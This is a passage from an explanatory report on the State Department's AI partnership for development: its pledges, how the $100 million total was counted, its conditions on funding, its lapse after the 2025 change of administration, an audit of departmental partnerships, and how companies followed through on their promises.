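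The budget line also includes nothing about removing posts or monitoring Americans. Warning a religious minority that a rumour is spreading and that a mob may follow is different from deleting the rumour, so it would be wrong to call the package a censorship programme. But the Department did not say which countries it had in mind, who would define disinformation, or what would happen to posts the software flagged. A system that finds threats against a minority could also help a hostile government find that minority's own posts. The campaigners had good reason to ask about safeguards, even though the sum was small.

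### How far rivalry with China drove the programme

Trump's officials are open about competing with China. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) quotes David Fogel of the Commerce Department as saying of the export programme, "This is a race America has to win." Under Blinken, competition with China was a less visible motive, though Fick had raised it in the Senate.

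In the summer of 2024, Fick's bureau at the U.S. Department of State published *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*, which invited organisations to compete for a single award of up to $3 million over three years for AI work at and around the UN. (The disinformation money is a separate, similar sum.) The award's funding came from the Countering PRC Influence Fund, which Congress created to oppose the influence of the People's Republic of China. The project's main goal began with the words "Demonstrate visible U.S. leadership on AI at United Nations institutions".

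The project's details fit that goal. The winner would train officials and civil society groups from 12 to 24 countries. It could also run workshops for governments on UNESCO's ethics recommendation, "in ways consistent with U.S. policy preferences". One measure of success was the number of civil society groups that spoke up at the UN for AI and human rights in line with those preferences. The bureau also listed growing markets for American technology among the broader aims the project should serve.

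But much of the work would have been useful even without rivalry with China. It included help with drafting national AI policies and support for civil society groups to attend training around UN meetings, and the winner could add assessments of AI's effects on human rights. The choice of fund is also weaker evidence than it looks, because officials often have to use an existing fund that a project can plausibly fit, and Congress has been more willing to pay for competition with China than for most foreign assistance. No source found so far ties this call to the $15 million that Blinken promised in 2023, so the call is not evidence of what the rest of that money was for.

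Rivalry with China was clearly one motive, and an important one for this project, but it does not explain the whole programme. The United States had welcomed China as a co-sponsor of its own resolution that March, and the companies had commercial reasons to take part whatever China did. The countries chosen for the $3 million project would be a better test, since they would show whether the Department went where the need was greatest or where China was most active. The call left that choice until after the award.

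## What was promised and what was delivered

At the two meetings, governments and companies promised cash, free computing, training and commercial investment. The main pledges below come from the U.S. State Department's statement on the 2023 meeting and its fact sheet on the 2024 launch.

| Year | Who | What | How much | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | Foreign assistance | $15 million | No date |
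| 2023 | Spain | Venture capital fund; green AI programme; Latin American fund | €8 billion; €300 million; €300 million | No date |
| 2023 | United Kingdom | Fund for predicting crises with AI | £1.07 million | No date |
| 2023 | Amazon | Scholarships and teaching | $10 million a year | Ongoing |
| 2023 | Google | Projects for victims of disasters and climate change | $10 million | No date |
| 2023 | IBM | AI training | 2 million people | 2026 |
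| 2023 | Microsoft | AI training and certificates | 2 million people | "This year" |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Grants and API credits | Over $1 million | No date |
| 2024 | United States | Foreign assistance and other programmes | $10 million and $23 million | No date |
| 2024 | Amazon | Cloud credits; AI training | $10 million; 2 million people | No date; 2025 |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Access to Claude for government projects | Up to $1 million | No date |
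| 2024 | Google | Grants for AI training | $120 million, with $10 million for the Partnership | No date |
| 2024 | IBM | Expertise and technology for environmental projects; AI training | Up to $45 million; 2 million people | 2028; 2026 |
| 2024 | Meta | Grants, training and advertising credits | Over $10 million | 2025 |
| 2024 | Microsoft | Data centres, connectivity and skills, including training | Over $12 billion; 5 million people | 2025 |
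| 2024 | Nvidia | Training | $10 million a year | No end date |
| 2024 | OpenAI | API credits | $1 million to begin with | No date |

The 2023 statement includes no pledge from Anthropic, Meta or Inflection AI. Japan promised to invest in people in developing countries without giving a figure. Spain's €8 billion, much larger than the other figures, was the full size of a venture capital fund for start-ups rather than aid.

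The sums are hard to compare. An aid group can pay for salaries or electricity with a cash grant, but not with computing credits. Companies also value the credits at their own prices, which are probably well above what the computing costs them. They mostly measure training by the number of people trained, and someone who finishes a short online course may count the same as someone who earns a certificate. Microsoft's $12 billion included data centres that the company would own and charge customers to use.

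Excluding Google's wider training fund, most of the money announced at Grand Central was to come from the US government, subject to conditions.

### The conditions on the government's money

Blinken promised the $15 million in 2023 and the $23 million in 2024 "working with Congress". The other $10 million was "subject to the availability of funds". Both phrases meant that the money was planned but not yet available.

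Congress funds foreign assistance each year through broad accounts. The State Department proposes how to divide an account among programmes and consults the committees in charge. It then invites organisations to bid, chooses one and signs an agreement. A pledge can fail at any of these steps. When the department invited bids for the $3 million UN project in the summer of 2024, it had identified the account the money would come from but reserved the right to "make no award".

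The process is also slow. The UN project drew on the budget for the 2023 fiscal year, which had ended the previous September. On a similar timetable, money Blinken pledged in September 2024 would probably not have reached anyone before he left office four months later.

Only the $10 million was explicitly for the Partnership's aims, including access to compute credits. The $23 million was for a collection of programmes, and the five examples in the fact sheet account for nearly all of it. They included the work on democracy and disinformation, about $5 million for academic and professional exchanges, $1.3 million for USAID's work on responsible AI, and $1.2 million for the policy framework in the Americas.

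### Adding up the $100 million

The Department did not itemise the "more than $100 million" in its fact sheet. The individual entries suggest one way to reach it, in millions of dollars:

- Amazon 10 + Anthropic 1 + Google 10 + Meta 10 + Nvidia 10 (for one year) + OpenAI 1 = 42
- Adding IBM's 45 = 87
- Adding the government's 33 = 120

This is a reconstruction, not the Department's own arithmetic, and other combinations also reach $100 million. Counting only the $10 million in assistance that was for the Partnership gives a total of $97 million, and a second year of Nvidia's training brings it above $100 million. Google's $120 million fund would exceed $100 million by itself. But without IBM, the total falls to $75 million, unless more of Google's fund or several more years of Nvidia's training are included. The headline figure may therefore depend on an IBM programme for environmental projects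 that runs until 2028.

The size of Nvidia's contribution is also uncertain. According to Zafar's *US Announces $100 Million In AI Partnership*, Ned Finkle promised $10 million a year at Grand Central, and the fact sheet has the same figure. In the company's blog post, Berry put the training at about $10 million without saying whether that was annual. Over three years, the difference would be $20 million.

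The headline figure cannot include Microsoft's $12 billion or the $500 million in free access that Brad Smith promised to more than 30,000 non-profits in the Global South, which Zafar also reported. The Department probably left these out because they were on a different scale from the other commitments, although it described the $12 billion as Microsoft's contribution to the Partnership.

In the fact sheet, the U.S. Department of State wrote that the members "commit" the money. By January 2025, it was describing the total more cautiously, writing in its flyer inviting expressions of interest that the members had "announced plans to provide" it.

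### How much of the money was new

A pledge adds something only if the money was not already planned or announced. Several of these fail that test.

In September 2023, IBM promised to train two million people within three years. It repeated the promise a year later with the same deadline. Amazon's 2023 pledge involved a scholarship programme that had started in 2021 and had already awarded $15 million to 3,000 students before the library meeting.

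Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the $120 million fund in a speech at the UN's Summit of the Future, a separate event, according to The Decoder. *Google just dropped millions of dollars to teach more people* (Thier, 2024) reported that Google had already put $75 million into an "AI Opportunity Fund" aimed at American workers that April. It is unclear whether the global fund included any of that money.

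Microsoft's $12 billion and Meta's $10 million both covered 2024 and 2025, so almost nine months of the spending period had passed when Blinken launched the Partnership. Microsoft's $500 million in free access could easily have been part of its usual giving, since the company had given away or discounted $3.8 billion worth of technology in a single year before the 2023 meeting.

The pledges most likely to be new are Amazon's $10 million in credits, Anthropic's $1 million, one year of Nvidia's training and OpenAI's $1 million. Together they total about $22 million. The government's $10 million for the Partnership may also have been new, but the $23 million is harder to judge because some of it was for exchanges and other work that the Department pays for every year.

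An Amazon scholarship helps a student in Nairobi even if the company had already announced it before Blinken's meetings, but funding committed earlier should not be counted as a result of those meetings.

### What happened to the government's share

The Department was still trying to get the Partnership going in Blinken's last weeks. It invited expressions of interest, due by 31 January 2025, and apparently sent the flyer to its embassies. On 17 January, Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK, 2025) passed on the call, describing it as a call for projects under an initiative with $10 million in State Department funding.

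Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, understood the offer differently, as probably a way of distributing Anthropic's $1 million. He inferred from the terms that each project needed a government-affiliated leader and a use for Claude, either directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud. Both accounts could be right, as the Department had said that its $10 million would help pay for access to compute credits. But four months after the launch, would-be applicants still could not tell what they could get.

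On 20 January, eleven days before the deadline, Trump took office and ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign development assistance. The Department could not easily make new awards during the freeze. The administration then closed USAID, which was to run the $1.3 million responsible AI programme. In July 2025, the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its cyber and digital bureau, effectively splitting it up, according to Okolo.

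In January 2026, Okolo described the Partnership as "inoperational" in one passage and its status as "unclear" in another. There is no known closure notice, award from the January 2025 call, or later activity under the Partnership's name. It most likely lapsed when the officials responsible for it left and its funding stopped.

Related work also declined. Okolo reports that the Global AI Research Agenda is no longer operating and that AI Connect, a State Department programme run with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had held no events since November 2024.

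The cyber and digital bureau still existed in some form in 2026, when it invited bids for a new AI aid programme. The U.S. Department of State's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* offers $4 million to one American organisation over three years. The winner could do some of what Blinken had wanted, including training foreign officials, giving them cloud credits and helping governments write national AI strategies.

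The bureau has a different purpose, though. It wants to prepare countries that "will ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies", and it plans to count the deals that involve American companies. It also wants to discourage heavy regulation and limit the use of Chinese AI. Its statement of goals mentions neither the Partnership nor the Sustainable Development Goals.

The $4 million comes from the 2024 fiscal year, which ended a week after Blinken spoke at Grand Central. Officials may once have intended some of it for the Partnership, but nothing in the call shows this. This money was also "pending availability of funds", so the condition on Blinken's pledge was not unusual.

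In August 2026, the Department offered a much larger sum, up to $50 million in foreign assistance, for a platform to track AI supply chains, with a pilot in Panama (Granted, *The State Department Just Put $50 Million of Foreign Assistance*, 2026). That is more than the $33 million Blinken announced for all his AI programmes in 2024. Foreign assistance for AI has continued under Trump, but with much less emphasis on development.

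### How well the Department tracked its partnerships

Even without a change of government, the Department might have struggled to show what the Partnership had achieved. *Audit of Department of State Administration of Public-Private Partnerships* (2025), by the Department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined how the Department had managed earlier partnerships with companies and other outside groups.

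The auditors examined ten partnerships, on subjects such as HIV treatment, climate start-ups and study abroad. The AI Partnership could not have been included, because the auditors chose from partnerships active between the 2018 and 2023 fiscal years.

Officials generally had good reasons for setting up the ten partnerships, and they checked the partners' backgrounds in nine cases. The later stages were weaker. Of the 27 memos the auditors read requesting approval for a partnership or a change to one, 18 lacked something the rules required, most often details of the funding, the expected duration or a draft memorandum of understanding. Bureaus did not monitor their partnerships consistently, and the Department's central database had missing and wrong information. Five of the six staff members the auditors interviewed had not taken the available training on partnerships.

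One case shows why announcements should be treated with caution. In 2016, John Kerry, then Secretary of State, announced a partnership with Airbnb to help American students study in China. When the auditors asked for the approval memo, officials replied that none was necessary because the arrangement had never been a partnership. The auditors disagreed, citing its memorandum of understanding, shared responsibilities and considerable publicity, and concluded that it should have gone through the full approval process.

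There is no evidence that the AI Partnership skipped approval in this way. In 2024, before the launch, the Department had also added requirements for reporting to the database. But poor records of what companies contributed would have been a bigger problem for the AI Partnership than for most, because companies supply about 73 per cent of the money in the reconstruction of the $100 million above. Across the 93 partnerships active in the period the auditors studied, the government supplied about 77 per cent.

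### What the companies did

In 2023, OpenAI promised to support organisations building AI tools for the Goals, partly through an accelerator with Turn.io, a company that makes chat services for social projects. A year later, OpenAI (2024) named I-Stem as one of the winners of a Turn.io contest. I-Stem uses AI to make content accessible to blind and low-vision people in India, so that they can find work. The winner of another contest, KOBI, helps students with dyslexia learn to read. OpenAI said it had given credits and technical advice to these winners and to dozens of other organisations.

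OpenAI's 2024 pledge, the OpenAI Academy, also went ahead. It was to start in low- and middle-income countries, and one of its programmes is in India. The business magazine Entrepreneur reported that OpenAI was to provide API credits "worth up to USD 100,000" to 50 fellows or start-ups under the Indian government's AI programme. That would be about $2,000 each if $100,000 was the total, or up to $5 million in all, five times the original pledge, if it was the limit for each recipient. In Thailand, OpenAI offered technical advice and $2,000 in credits to each team in a start-up programme focused on health and education.

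By autumn 2026, the Academy was also serving Americans. OpenAI listed events for October and November that included a session for small businesses in Wisconsin and online help for American schoolteachers. None of these announcements includes the total credits OpenAI has given out in poorer countries, so it is unclear whether or when it used up the initial $1 million.

Microsoft had a clear setback with the $1 billion data centre it planned in Kenya with G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates. The centre was to run on geothermal power. Kenya's president, William Ruto, announced the project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024, four months before the Grand Central meeting.

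The project stalled because Kenya's government would not guarantee that public bodies would buy as much computing each year as Microsoft wanted, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. In May 2026, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* described the centre as unlikely to go ahead, though nobody had formally cancelled it.

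The data centre was still stuck in September, when Microsoft chose Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead its East African business. In *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, Whitehead (2026) called the project the company's "most stalled" in Africa.

Microsoft's request was reasonable for a business, since an unused data centre loses money. But it shows that a pledge of commercial investment can mean little for a country that cannot promise enough customers. The fact sheet does not name the Kenyan project, and $1 billion is a twelfth of what Microsoft promised, so the company could have met its overall target without building anything in Kenya.

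Google's contribution is harder to trace because its $10 million for the Partnership is apparently part of the $120 million training fund, and the Department did not specify which grants would count toward the $10 million.

How far Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Nvidia kept their promises has yet to be checked. The deadlines for Meta's spending and Amazon's AI training passed at the end of 2025. IBM's deadline for training two million people falls in 2026, and it has until the end of 2028 to provide its $45 million. Amazon's and IBM's training targets are worldwide, so either company could meet its target while reaching few people in the countries the Partnership was meant to help. Researchers would need figures for each country to judge the results.
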